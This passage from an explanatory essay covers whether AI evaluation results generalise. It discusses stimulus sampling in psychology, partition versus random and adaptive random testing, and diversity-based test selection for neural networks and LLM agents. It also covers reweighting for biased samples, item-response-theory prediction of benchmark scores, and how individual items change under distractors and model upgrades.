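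Tal Yarkoni makes the statistical version of this complaint in *The generalizability crisis*, extending Clark's argument about words to nearly everything in an experiment. Psychologists routinely treat the people in a study as a sample from a larger population, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalise over these as well. He argues that this can greatly increase the rate of false positives, and that the broad verbal conclusions of many papers have no meaningful connection to the numbers behind them.

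*The Generalizability Crisis Revisited* recounts one of Yarkoni's examples. In a large replication published in 2014, people who described a criminal they had seen on video were later worse at recognising him than people who had done an unrelated task. All the participants had watched the same video. Suppose describing a face has no effect on average, but the effect varies from video to video with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A very large study with one randomly chosen video would then find an effect of at least 10 points, in either direction, about a third of the time. With 25 videos, the standard deviation of the average would fall to 2 points.

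According to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, most brain researchers would question a comparison between five highly variable people in one condition and five in another, yet many routinely make the equivalent comparison with stimuli.

### Varying many features at once

In *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018) tried a remedy by randomising nearly every incidental feature of a published experiment. In the original, people moved a mouse pointer to the centre of a bullseye and clicked. Just before the bullseye appeared, a letter signalled whether to favour speed or accuracy. On some trials, strings of symbols shown before and after the letter masked it. The original researchers reported that the letter influenced people even when it appeared too briefly for them to notice.

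In the new study, software set the values of 14 features at random, for most of them giving every value in a range an equal chance. These features included the durations of the letter and the masks, the length of the pauses, the colours, the contrasts and the symbols in the masks. A fifteenth feature was the laboratory. The six laboratories, in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States, took part by arrangement and were not chosen at random. The software drew new values before every block of 40 trials, so each block was a small experiment with its own settings. The 346 participants did up to 14 blocks each, making up to 4,844 small experiments.

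On average, people clicked 3.4 mm closer to the centre after a masked letter signalling accuracy than after one signalling speed. But the standard deviation of this effect across small experiments was 6.5 mm, and a model with no effect fitted about three quarters of them better. Baribault and colleagues measured how much the effect varied with each feature by dividing its standard deviation across the feature's values by its average size. They suggest treating the effect as robust to a feature if this ratio is below about a quarter or a third.

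| Feature varied | Variation in the effect, relative to its average |
|---|---|
| Length of the blank interval | 0.93 |
| Duration of the masked letter | 0.90 |
| Durations of the individual masks | 0.42 to 0.52 |
| Laboratory | 0.36 |
| Contrasts | 0.21 to 0.22 |
| Colours | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Symbols in the masks | 0.06 |

The importance of timing suggested that the effect might depend on whether people could see the letter. After each block, they had also tried to identify the letter under the same settings. The masked letter affected their clicks only in settings where they identified it at least 68% of the time. Where they could not consciously see it, the data supported an effect of zero. The average of 3.4 mm combined settings where the letter was visible with settings where it was not, so it was not evidence of unconscious influence.

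Varying the settings revealed more here than a faithful repetition would have. A team that chose settings just above the threshold of visibility might have confirmed the original finding, while a team just below it might have failed to, and neither would have known why. Baribault and colleagues found the reason because they recorded the settings of every block and compared them; if they had only averaged across the settings, they would have reported an effect.

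They also say that claims of generality apply only to the conditions the study tested. All 4,844 small experiments used a bullseye, a mouse and a single letter, and the participants came from university pools. The results do not show what would happen with spoken cues. A research team also cannot expect to think of every feature that might matter.

### What carries over to learned systems

A metastudy is easier to run on a language model than on people, who get tired and have to be paid. The company could draw a language, a tone, a length and a number of purchases at random for each of 5,000 small experiments, run each with and without the extra line in the instructions, and look for settings where the line does harm. It also wouldn't have to generalise from a sample of participants to everyone else, as a psychologist with 346 people does, because it can test the same model that its customers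 will use, provided the supplier doesn't change it.

Generalising to new settings is harder. Baribault and colleagues left many features unvaried, and a reader can accept some of those choices because of what scientists know about human vision. People in Groningen and Irvine have much the same eyes and visual system, so if the colour of the target makes no difference to 346 of them, it is unlikely to make a large difference to the next person. This shared biology supports all five principles for generalising, especially the judgement about which differences are irrelevant.

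Evaluators cannot rely on that judgement when they test a language model. Ball and colleagues found that GPT-4 became much worse at counting words in a list when the words were changed, which few people would expect of a person. Evaluators may therefore have to vary features that a psychologist could safely leave fixed, and there are far too many such features to vary them all.

It is also unclear how far a result on one model applies to another. Two models may differ in their training data, their design and how their developers corrected their behaviour, and so have less in common than any two people. They may also have been trained on much of the same text, or one may have been trained on the other's output, and so they could share weaknesses that no person has. If the company replaces its model, it can use the old results to decide which features to vary first, but it will have to run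 the small experiments again.

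## Do varied tests find more failures than random ones?

The company's engineers want to find and fix failures before customers run into them. Random samples of ordinary requests reveal failures slowly because the model handles most requests well. Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether varying the tests finds more failures. Most of their evidence suggests that variety alone helps a little, and that knowing where a program is likely to fail helps much more.

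Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, recommend peculiar inputs for finding failures, such as a refund request for something bought on 29 February. They argue that only tests on typical inputs can justify confidence that a system will work in daily use.

### Partition testing and random testing

In *random testing*, the tester draws inputs by chance from everything the program could receive. In *partition testing*, she divides the inputs into non-overlapping groups and tests at least one from each. She can base the groups on the specification, the program's code or her own suspicions.

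In *Proportional sampling strategy*, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) trace the debate to two books. Thayer and colleagues recommended random testing for the final testing of a program in 1978, but a year later Myers called it "probably the poorest" way to choose tests.

A small example shows how either answer could be right. Suppose a program accepts 100 different inputs and fails on five of them, and a tester can run only two tests. If she picks both inputs at random, with repeats allowed, her chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

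Suppose a tester divides 100 inputs, five of which fail, into two groups and tests one random input from each. If one group consists of exactly the five failing inputs, she is certain to find a failure. If one group is a single correct input and the other is the remaining 99, her chance is 5/99, or 5.05%. This is worse than picking two inputs at random from all 100, because one of her two tests always goes to an input that cannot fail.

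For any set of groups, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − Π(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

where θᵢ is the share of inputs in group i that fail, nᵢ is the number of tests in that group, and Π means multiplying over all the groups. The tester would like a group with a high θᵢ, but she can be sure of making one only if she already knows where the failures are. Hamlet and Taylor compare defining groups after the fact to a kind of archery in which one shoots first and then paints the target where the arrow fell.

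### Proportional allocation

A tester who knows nothing about where the failures are can still make sure she does no worse than random testing by giving each group the same share of the tests as it has of the inputs. With two tests, for example, she could split the 100 inputs into halves and test one input from each.

To see why this is safe, let wᵢ be group i's share of the inputs, so that nᵢ = n × wᵢ for n tests in all. The chance of missing every failure is then

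[Π(1 − θᵢ)^wᵢ]ⁿ

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' success rates. A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, which here is the program's overall success rate, 1 − θ. The tester's chance of missing every failure is therefore at most (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is the chance under random testing.

Spreading tests across types usually raises the chance of finding a failure only slightly. Suppose a system fails on five of 100 inputs, and the inputs are divided by type into two halves of 50. Two tests drawn at random from all 100 inputs, with replacement, have a 9.75% chance of finding at least one failure. Drawing one test at random from each half raises that chance to 10% if all five failures are in the same half, and to 9.76% if they are split two and three.

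Weyuker and Jeng published the first formal analysis of partition testing in 1991. They proved that partition testing is never worse than random testing if the groups are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests. They also found that a poor partition can be many times weaker than random testing. Chen and colleagues describe a later proof that extends the first result to groups of any size, provided each group gets tests in proportion to its size. The same proof shows that no other allocation is safe for every program, because some group would get less than its share of the tests, and all the failures might be in that group.

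Ntafos objected in 1998 that allocating tests in exact proportion to group size can require a huge number of tests. If one group has 1 input and another has 99, it takes 100 tests, as many as there are inputs. Chen and colleagues replied that a tester can come close by testing one input from each group, then giving each further test to the group with the smallest fraction of its inputs tested. They also denied having called the method the best available. It is a cautious choice for a tester who knows nothing about the failures, and one who has good information should use that information.

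In one experiment, Chan and colleagues planted errors in published programs and divided each program's inputs into as many equal groups as there were tests. The improvement over random testing averaged about 7.5%, but it reached 27% for some programs and was statistically insignificant for others.

### The classic comparisons

Duran and Ntafos started the quantitative debate in 1984 with a simulation of programs whose inputs fell into 25 or 50 groups. They compared random testing with partition testing, which here meant testing one input from each group. Each group had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on more than 98% of inputs. In the other groups, it failed on less than 4.9%. How often inputs fell into each group also varied at random. Partition testing did only slightly better than random testing, though many readers expected it to win easily under these conditions.

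Hamlet and Taylor report that in one of these cases, 32 random tests were as effective on average as 25 partition tests. The partition was therefore worthwhile only if each of its tests, including a share of the work of devising the groups, took less than 1.28 times the effort of a random test. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much analysis each test can require before random testing becomes more efficient than an ideal method that tests exactly one input from each error-based group.

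Hamlet and Taylor suspected that the simulation had been unfair to partition testing, so they varied the number of groups, the tests per group and the failure rates. In these variations, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. When they changed the model so that inputs seldom fell by chance into the groups most likely to fail, random testing's relative effectiveness dropped from 90% to as low as 77%.

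The company should expect partition testing to help in this situation. If 1% of its customers try for an unauthorised discount, 25 random requests will include such an attempt only 22% of the time. A tester who makes discount attempts a separate group will always include one. But the benefit comes from suspecting that these requests are risky. Setting aside a test for an equally rare but harmless group, such as customers asking about gift wrapping, would waste that test.

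*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) defends the usefulness of partition testing and argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were incorrect. Hamlet and Taylor themselves called partition testing an essential part of software development. Because a catastrophic failure may be too rare for random testing to find before users do, they thought testers had to construct groups of inputs specifically to look for it.

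### When does a passed group inspire confidence?

Testers divide inputs into groups in the hope that all the inputs in a group are interchangeable. Hamlet and Taylor call a group *homogeneous* if the program succeeds on every input in it or fails on every one. One test is then enough to show whether the program works for the whole group. A pass is much weaker evidence if the group is mixed, since a program that fails on 5% of the inputs in a group will still pass one random test 95% of the time.

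To show how hard it is to guarantee homogeneity, they use a program that reads the lengths of a triangle's three sides and prints its type. Suppose a tester groups the inputs by both the answer the specification requires and the answer the program gives. One group contains isosceles triangles that the program labels "isosceles", another contains isosceles triangles that it labels "equilateral", and so on. Every group is homogeneous, and passing one test from each nonempty group would prove the program correct.

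The tester doesn't know which kinds of input the program mislabels. She can try many isosceles triangles without finding one that it gets wrong. To show that no such triangle exists, she would have to prove the program correct by other means, which would make the tests unnecessary.

When the groups are imperfect, the tester can always blame a later failure on having divided the inputs too coarsely. If the company tests one refund request, gets a pass, and then finds that the model mishandles requests from customers with two purchases, it can put those requests in a separate group. But the earlier pass gave it no reason to do so. Because a language model's answers vary, even a group containing a single message can produce both passes and failures.

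Homogeneity mattered less for finding failures. In Hamlet and Taylor's simulations, making the failure-prone groups much less homogeneous reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%. They concluded that a few groups with unusually high failure rates are more useful than many nearly homogeneous groups with ordinary rates. A group on which the model fails 40% of the time is a good place to look for failures, although one passed test there would be weak evidence that the model is reliable.

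Once the engineers have corrected every fault of the kind they were looking for, passing the tests that found those faults gives little reason for confidence that the system has no others.

### Spreading the tests apart

*Adaptive random testing* spreads tests out without first dividing the inputs into groups. The procedure is simple:

1. Run one input chosen at random.
2. Draw several candidates at random.
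3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest input already tested.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is greatest, then return to step 2.

Suppose the company measures distance by message length and has already tested messages of 20 and 80 words. The next candidates have 25, 50 and 95 words, so their distances to the nearest tested message are 5, 30 and 15. The company tests the 50-word message because its distance is the largest.

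The method assumes that failing inputs cluster together, with stretches of passing inputs between the clusters. If so, a message close in length to one that passed will probably pass too, and the company learns more by testing a message of a very different length. Spreading the tests out by length won't help if the failures are scattered singly or have nothing to do with length.

*Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) criticized the method partly for the amount of computation it requires. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, explain that the number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. If each test is chosen from ten candidates, choosing 100 tests takes about 50,000 comparisons, and choosing 10,000 takes about 500 million.

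Arcuri and Briand also objected that earlier evaluations had used unrealistically high failure rates, which make calculating distances seem less time-consuming than it is. If one input in ten fails, random testing needs about ten tests to find a failure, and the time spent calculating distances is hardly noticeable. If one in 10,000 fails, it needs about 10,000 tests, and the tester might do better to use the calculating time to run more random tests.

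Defenders reply that the time spent calculating distances matters little when each test is slow, because a computer can do the calculations while the tests run. This argument suits language models because they take time to answer and evaluators often have to ask them the same question several times.

High failure rates are also more realistic for AI systems than for finished software. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) studied test selection for AI agents on ten benchmarks, and the median agent failed between 27% and 77% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. The objection still applies to rare failures, which a company will look for once it has fixed the common ones.

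### Coverage and diversity in neural networks

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its *code coverage*, the share of the program's lines or branches that the tests run. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because every input goes through the same calculations. Researchers therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's neurons (its simple computing units) that the tests activate. Several refinements followed, but critics doubted that neuron coverage helped much in finding errors.

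*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) summarises the dispute over neuron coverage measures. A few inputs are usually enough to reach high coverage. Supporters had mostly tested the measures on adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. Other researchers tested them on natural images and found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) adds that the measures count coverage from unrealistic inputs.

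Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried measuring the diversity of the images instead. They used a separate network to turn each image into a list of numbers describing its visual features, and compared three measures:

- *Geometric diversity* treats each list as an arrow and measures the volume that the arrows span. If V is the matrix with one image per row, the measure is det(VVᵀ), the square of that volume. Two arrows at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1), score 1, while the nearly parallel pair (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) scores 0.01.
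- *Normalized compression distance* uses a file-compression program. Similar items compress well together, so a set that compresses badly counts as diverse.
- *Standard deviation* measures how far the images' features spread around their averages.

The researchers first tested the diversity measures on sets of 100 images containing between one and ten types of object. Geometric diversity rose steadily with the number of types, but compression distance did not. Compression distance also took about an hour to compute for each set, so they dropped it.

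Many of a network's errors have the same cause, so the researchers grouped similar misclassified images together and counted each group as one fault. They checked the groups by retraining two networks on most of the images in one group at a time. The networks then correctly classified on average 67% to 69% of the remaining images in that group, compared with 28% to 30% of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect partly separate causes.

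In random test sets of 100 to 1,000 images, geometric diversity had a rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.37 with the number of faults for two of the networks studied. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a more diverse set always revealed more faults. The coverage measures mostly had no significant correlation with faults. In preliminary experiments, diversity had no significant correlation with the number of misclassified images, so the more diverse sets tended to reveal more kinds of error but not more errors overall. An engineer may prefer this, since failures with different causes give her more to repair than the same number with a single cause.

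Results from driving simulations are less encouraging. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, found that the usual diversity measures had zero, weak or inconsistent correlations with the number of bugs found. Their own measures correlated strongly. They calculate these by finding the features of a driving scenario that best separate failures from passes, plotting the scenarios on a map based on those features, and measuring the area covered. Some of the strong correlation is expected, because they use the test results to draw the map. This result still fits Hamlet and Taylor's conclusion, since variety was most useful in features already known to affect failure.

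Partition testing is also harder for learned systems because nobody has written a specification of the inputs that could be used to form the groups. Dola and colleagues train a network to compress the training images into a few numbers that capture features such as size and position. They divide the range of each number into intervals, then count how many combinations of intervals the tests cover, ignoring unrealistic images. In their experiments, test sets with higher coverage tended to contain more inputs that revealed faults. Because the groups come from the training data, this kind of coverage is a poor guide to anything that data left out.

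### Prompts and agents

Yoon and colleagues modified adaptive random testing to work on language models. They tested 46 prompt templates (fixed instructions with gaps for the user's text) on GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, both now old models. Their program chose which input to run next from a pool of up to 1,000 existing inputs. They scored each ordering from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared, so a random order scores about 50.

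When the program measured distance by compression, the score improved by 7.24% on average, or about 3.6 points, but the change varied widely between tasks. The score rose from 48 to 83 on a task that involved following directions to work out a final position, and fell from 50 to 36 on one type of logic puzzle. The method did worse than a random order on 17 of the 46 templates, though often by less than a point.

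The choice of distance mattered too. On a task about counting objects, a compression-based method scored 81, while one based on sentence meaning scored 26. Two descriptions can differ widely in meaning but contain objects that are equally easy to count, so the second method varied something that had little to do with the failures. Yoon and colleagues suggest researchers might learn to predict which distance suits a task, but a company choosing one today could easily do worse than chance.

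Asgari and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from benchmarks for AI agents. They used published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, so they could see what each selection would have found without running the agents again. One benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 software problems for agents to fix. These are the median results for 13 agents when each method chose 100 of the 500:

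| How the tasks were chosen | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 |
| Category partition | 29.0 | 1.8 |
| Adaptive random | 27.4 | 2.1 |
| Judged difficulty | 53.0 | 25.8 |

Category partition sorts the tasks by features such as software project and description length, then takes one from each category in turn. This method and spreading the tasks apart each found barely more failures than random choice. Selecting tasks by judged difficulty nearly doubled the number of failures found. For this method, another language model rated each task on five aspects of difficulty without seeing any agent's results, and the researchers took the 100 tasks with the highest ratings.

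Harder tasks also cost more to run. The 100 judged most difficult cost about $80 per agent, and 100 random ones about $45. That is roughly $1.51 per failure for the difficult tasks and $1.64 for the random ones, before adding about $8 for the ratings, which can be reused for other agents. On a similar benchmark in several programming languages, the difficult tasks cost about $2.35 per failure and the random ones $1.95. Choosing difficult tasks therefore saved little or no money on these two benchmarks, but it helps a lot when engineers have limited time to read transcripts or when the number of tests is fixed. The researchers also counted failed tasks, not distinct causes, so some of the 53 failures may have had the same cause.

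When the aim was to estimate the success rate rather than find failures, category partition had the smallest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. But on a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. The researchers knew the errors because they had the results for every task. An evaluator with only the selected results could not have told whether her estimate was accurate. With a random sample, she could calculate a margin of error from the sample itself.

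### Why a search for failures gives the wrong rate

A developer who looked only at the tasks judged most difficult would think that a typical agent failed 53% of SWE-bench Verified, when the true figure is about 27%. The judge was good at picking tasks that agents fail, so those tasks were heavily overrepresented, and a better judge would have inflated the estimate further.

An evaluator can correct for this if she chooses by chance and knows each case's probability of selection. She divides each result by that probability, so that a case with a 1% chance of selection stands for 100 cases. The estimated failure rate is then

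(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

where N is the number of cases in the sampling frame, the sum is over the cases tested, yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and πᵢ is the probability that case i was selected.

Suppose the company has a log of 100,000 real requests, and a program flags 10,000 of them as difficult. Staff test 400 of the flagged requests and 100 of the others, drawn at random within each group. The model fails on 120 of the flagged requests and two of the others. The raw failure rate is 122 out of 500, or 24.4%. But each flagged request in the sample stands for 25 requests in the log, and each of the others stands for 900. The whole log therefore contains an estimated 120 × 25 + 2 × 900 = 4,800 failures, a rate of 4.8%.

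If the failure rates in the two groups really are 30% and 2%, the company can compare three ways of using 500 tests:

| Tests | Expected failures found | Standard error of the corrected rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 24 | 1.0 |
| 133 flagged, 367 others | 47 | 0.8 |
| 400 flagged, 100 others | 122 | 1.3 |

Testing mostly flagged requests finds five times as many failures as random testing, but it makes the estimate less precise because each failure among the other requests gets such a large weight. The middle option, a case of Neyman's stratified sampling, finds more failures than random testing and also gives a more precise estimate. This advantage depends on the program being good at flagging difficult requests. If the flags were useless, the corrected estimate would still be unbiased, but the company would gain nothing by using them.

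The correction doesn't work for a method that always takes the highest-rated cases. The 400 tasks that the judge rated lower had no chance of selection, so reweighting the other 100 can't account for them. Asgari and colleagues therefore compare uncorrected rates. To find failures and also get a valid rate, an evaluator could draw tasks at random, giving every task some chance of selection and higher-rated tasks a greater chance.

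For adaptive random testing, the selection probabilities are hard to write down, but a computer could estimate them by repeating the selection many times on the same list. This requires further testing if the next choice depends on earlier results. For example, Yoon and colleagues detected failures slightly sooner by measuring distances only from inputs that the model had passed, but repeating their selection would require the model's results on inputs nobody has run.

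The company can't apply this kind of correction to its original 100 discount attempts, because staff made them up instead of drawing them with known probabilities.

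## Do results on some kinds of test predict results on kinds left out?

The company's staff chose their kinds of test by judgement, so they have no formula for how well the results carry over to other kinds. The most direct way to check is to set aside the results on one kind, predict the model's success rate on it from the results on the others, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. Repeating this for each kind gives an average error.

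The check only works if the staff hold out whole kinds. Suppose they have ten kinds of 100 items each, and the model's success rate varies between kinds by 15 percentage points, as in the catalogue example. If they hold out ten random items from every kind and predict the score on those from the other 900 items, they will typically miss by about 4 points. If they hold out all 100 items of one kind and predict its score from the average of the other nine, they will typically miss by about 16. The first prediction is easier because the staff already have 90 results from every kind. Adding more items per kind shrinks the first error towards zero but hardly changes the second. Reynolds therefore advises evaluators to hold out whole templates or families of items, even when they only want to generalise to more questions written under the same rules.

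### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 65 language models. They gave each model the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in 27 datasets, and scored each answer as right or wrong. The tasks include school mathematics, programming, medical examinations, chemistry and reading comprehension.

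Their method comes from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human examinations. In a simple version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Here α is the question's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If α is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and a model two units below gets it right 12% of the time. Krumdick and colleagues mainly used a version with three abilities. One affects performance on every question, and the other two matter more on some questions than on others.

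The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers estimated the properties of every question from the answers of 55 models.
2. They took one of the other ten models and looked at its answers to a few questions from some of the tasks.
3. They estimated its abilities from those answers and predicted its scores on the remaining tasks.
4. They compared each prediction with the model's score on 128 questions they had kept back from that task.

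They repeated this with 20 random divisions of the models. They also compared three ways of choosing the questions in the second step: drawing them at random, selecting them all in advance for how informative they should be, or choosing each one based on the model's answers so far. In the simple version, the information a question provides is α²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gets it right. This is highest when p is one half, and falls to about a fifth of that when p is 0.95. In the version with several abilities, they chose the questions expected to most reduce the uncertainty in the predictions.

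After 16 questions chosen one at a time from 16 tasks, the method predicted a model's scores on the 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a score on 128 questions depends partly on luck. Someone who knew that a model's true success rate was 80% would still be off by about 3 points on average when predicting its score.

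For comparison, the researchers also predicted scores on a single known task, using answers to other questions from that same task. These are the average errors in percentage points, with the best way of choosing questions that each method allowed:

| Method | 2 questions | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own average, pulled towards other models' average | 15.2 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
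| Regression fitted to the task | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Item response theory, one ability | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory, several abilities | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

Adding questions reduced the error on known tasks almost to what chance variation alone would produce. On unseen tasks, going from 16 to 128 questions reduced it by only about a point. The choice of method also mattered less on known tasks, where using one ability predicted results about as well as using several.

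On unseen tasks, the version with one ability and the version with several predicted about equally well from a small number of informative questions. With more than about 32 questions, the version with several abilities did better. With 1,024 questions selected in advance, regression predicted better still, but it had an advantage because the researchers fitted a separate regression for each task they wanted to predict.

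Krumdick and colleagues kept the total number of questions fixed, at 128 for instance, and drew them at random from more tasks. Predictions for unseen tasks generally improved, even though each task contributed fewer questions.

### What "unseen" means here

The 112 tasks were new only to the model whose scores the researchers were predicting. The other 55 models had already answered every question in them, and the method used their results to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. The company would need results on gift-card tests from dozens of other models to predict its own model's success with gift cards this way. But if such tests exist, the company can run them on its own model too. The method can therefore save a good deal of money, but it can't predict success on requests that no model has been tested on.

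When the researchers took cost into account in choosing questions, a model had to read and write only 22,000 tokens (short pieces of text), instead of 141,000, for the error to fall to 7 points. The saving is large because questions differ greatly in length. An average question from one task about faulty tables cost about 60 times as much to run as one about world religions. Picking only the cheapest questions worked badly.

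Many of the unseen tasks were also closely related to seen ones. The researchers divided the tasks at random, and 57 of the 163 are subjects from one multiple-choice examination, MMLU, so a random choice of 16 tasks will usually include several of these. Two of the datasets also share task names, with both containing "object counting" and "word sorting". Holding out all of MMLU, or every multiple-choice test, would be a harder check and might produce a considerably larger error.

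An average error can also hide a serious mistake. If the predictions for 111 tasks miss by 6.6 points each and the prediction for the last one misses by 50, the average is still 7. Scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, remained notably hard to predict even after 128 questions. The hardest model to predict, at least for the version with one ability, was one its developer had specialised for mathematics. This is a concern for the company, because a supplier may have trained its model specially for customer service.

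The tasks are mostly short questions with clear answers, and Krumdick and colleagues warn that long conversations and complex tool use may need abilities that these questions don't measure. They also excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the main analysis. A preliminary trial on one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy on eight held-out tasks, but one model and eight tasks are too few to establish whether the pattern holds for reasoning models in general.

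### The general factor

We can learn so much about 112 tasks from sixteen answers because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Psychologists study such patterns with *factor analysis*. The analyst starts with a table of scores that has a row for every model and a column for every test. She tries to reproduce the table from a single number for each model and a single weight for each test. If this works well, she calls what the number measures a *general factor*. Otherwise, she adds a second number, then a third.

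A test's weight on a general factor is called its *loading*. If two tests share only that factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 imply a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in that test's scores that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.9 means the factor explains 81% of the variance.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) was an early attempt to find a general factor in language models' test scores. It used the scores of 591 publicly listed models on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human intelligence. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

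The researchers had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, including mathematical knowledge and reading, but their planned analysis gave impossible results, with negative variances. After exploring the data, they settled on a structure with a general factor, one narrower factor for knowledge and reading combined, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test, whereas European and American history correlated at 0.97. Short tests give noisier scores, which explains part of the low figure but not most of it. An evaluator couldn't have told from the tests' names which ones would predict each other.

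The size of a general factor also depends on which models the analyst includes. Suppose each test score is the sum of a model's general ability and a strength specific to that test, and these specific strengths vary by 10 points. If the models range from weak to excellent, so that general ability varies by 20 points, the correlation between two tests is 20²/(20² + 10²), or 0.8. If the analyst includes only the leading models, whose general ability varies by 5 points, the correlation between the same two tests falls to 5²/(5² + 10²), or 0.2. Krumdick and colleagues, whose first factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance, and Ilić and Gignac both mixed small models with much larger ones, which favours a strong general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's study, a model's number of adjustable parameters correlated at 0.54 with its general ability.

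How well one test predicts another also depends on which tests are chosen. *DEPART* (2026) compares models across languages and divides the variance in their scores among several sources. On tests of language understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance, and a model that was strong on one test tended to be strong on another. On the reasoning tests, which covered mathematics, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to, a model's strength on one test was a poor guide to its strength on the others. A company that tested a model only on general knowledge might find that those tests predicted one another well, but learn little from them about how well the model calculates refund dates.

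### Correlation across models is not consistency within one

Suppose three models succeed on 70%, 80% and 90% of refund requests, and on 20%, 30% and 40% of complaints, respectively. Their success rates on the two kinds of request are perfectly correlated, but every model does 50 percentage points worse on complaints. Someone who knew only the correlation and her own model's 90% success rate on refunds could not tell whether it would handle complaints well. She would also need to know how other models do on complaints.

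A model can also perform similarly on two kinds of test when the correlation between them is low. If every model succeeds on between 94% and 96% of both refunds and complaints, and the small differences are due to luck, the correlation will be close to zero even though each model does almost equally well on both. A correlation describes how models rank against each other, but the company mostly cares about how well its own model does, which the between-kind variance describes better than any general factor can.

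Even a correct prediction of a model's overall performance doesn't show which requests will fail. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this by putting 10,000-token passages of meaningless text in front of benchmark questions. They made the passages from invented words, each a random combination of letters. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and twice with each of ten passages.

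If Δᵢ is the change in the model's success rate on question i, the researchers compare two averages over N questions:

net change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

item movement = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

If one question becomes 20 percentage points easier and another 20 points harder, the net change is zero and the item movement is 20 points. Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, Reynolds reports a median absolute net change of 0.68 percentage points and a median item movement of 6.78 points.

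Some of that movement is noise from small samples. A question that a model answers correctly half the time will appear to move by about 13 points between two sets of 20 attempts, even if nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing random sets of answers given without the added text, and subtracted it. After this correction, the median movement is about 4 points, still several times the net change. Reynolds also cautions that the 32 comparisons share questions and related models, so they aren't 32 separate replications.

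The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88% of the movement. GPT-5.4's overall accuracy on one broad knowledge test fell by 2.1 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by about 26 points after the correction for chance.

Different distractions also affected different questions. On that knowledge test, GPT-5.4's question-by-question changes with one type of irrelevant material, such as web pages or earlier questions and answers, correlated at 0.37 on average with its changes with another type. Length made a bigger difference. The effects of 10 and 100 tokens of nonsense correlated at 0.59, but those of 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08. An evaluator who used short distractions to find the fragile questions could hardly have predicted which questions long distractions would affect, though the model's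 overall accuracy barely changed.

The main experiment switched reasoning off where possible. Allowing GPT-5.4 a little reasoning sharply reduced the movement but did not eliminate it. It is less clear whether the same questions are fragile across models. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between models in how individual questions changed. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), which examines a benchmark of questions about supplied documents, found that the models' lists of most unstable questions overlapped about nine times as much as expected by chance. The two results are compatible, since the same questions could be unstable across models without changing in the same direction. The second study also suggests that some of the overlap comes from the computing infrastructure rather than the models.

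Replacing a model can also change results on individual questions while barely changing the average. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of two open models, asking each question ten times. Most questions showed no reliable change, including 78.7% of those put to the two versions of Llama. Among the Llama questions that did change, the median shift was 50 points, but improvements and losses largely cancelled out. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compares 2,700 questions before and after a commercial upgrade and reports 457 reliable changes. Detecting them required 50 answers to each question, and the same statistical test found none when given one answer from each version. The company could therefore run its 1,000 tests once on each model, get 5% failures both times, and not know which requests had reliably got worse.

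### Do questionnaires predict behaviour?

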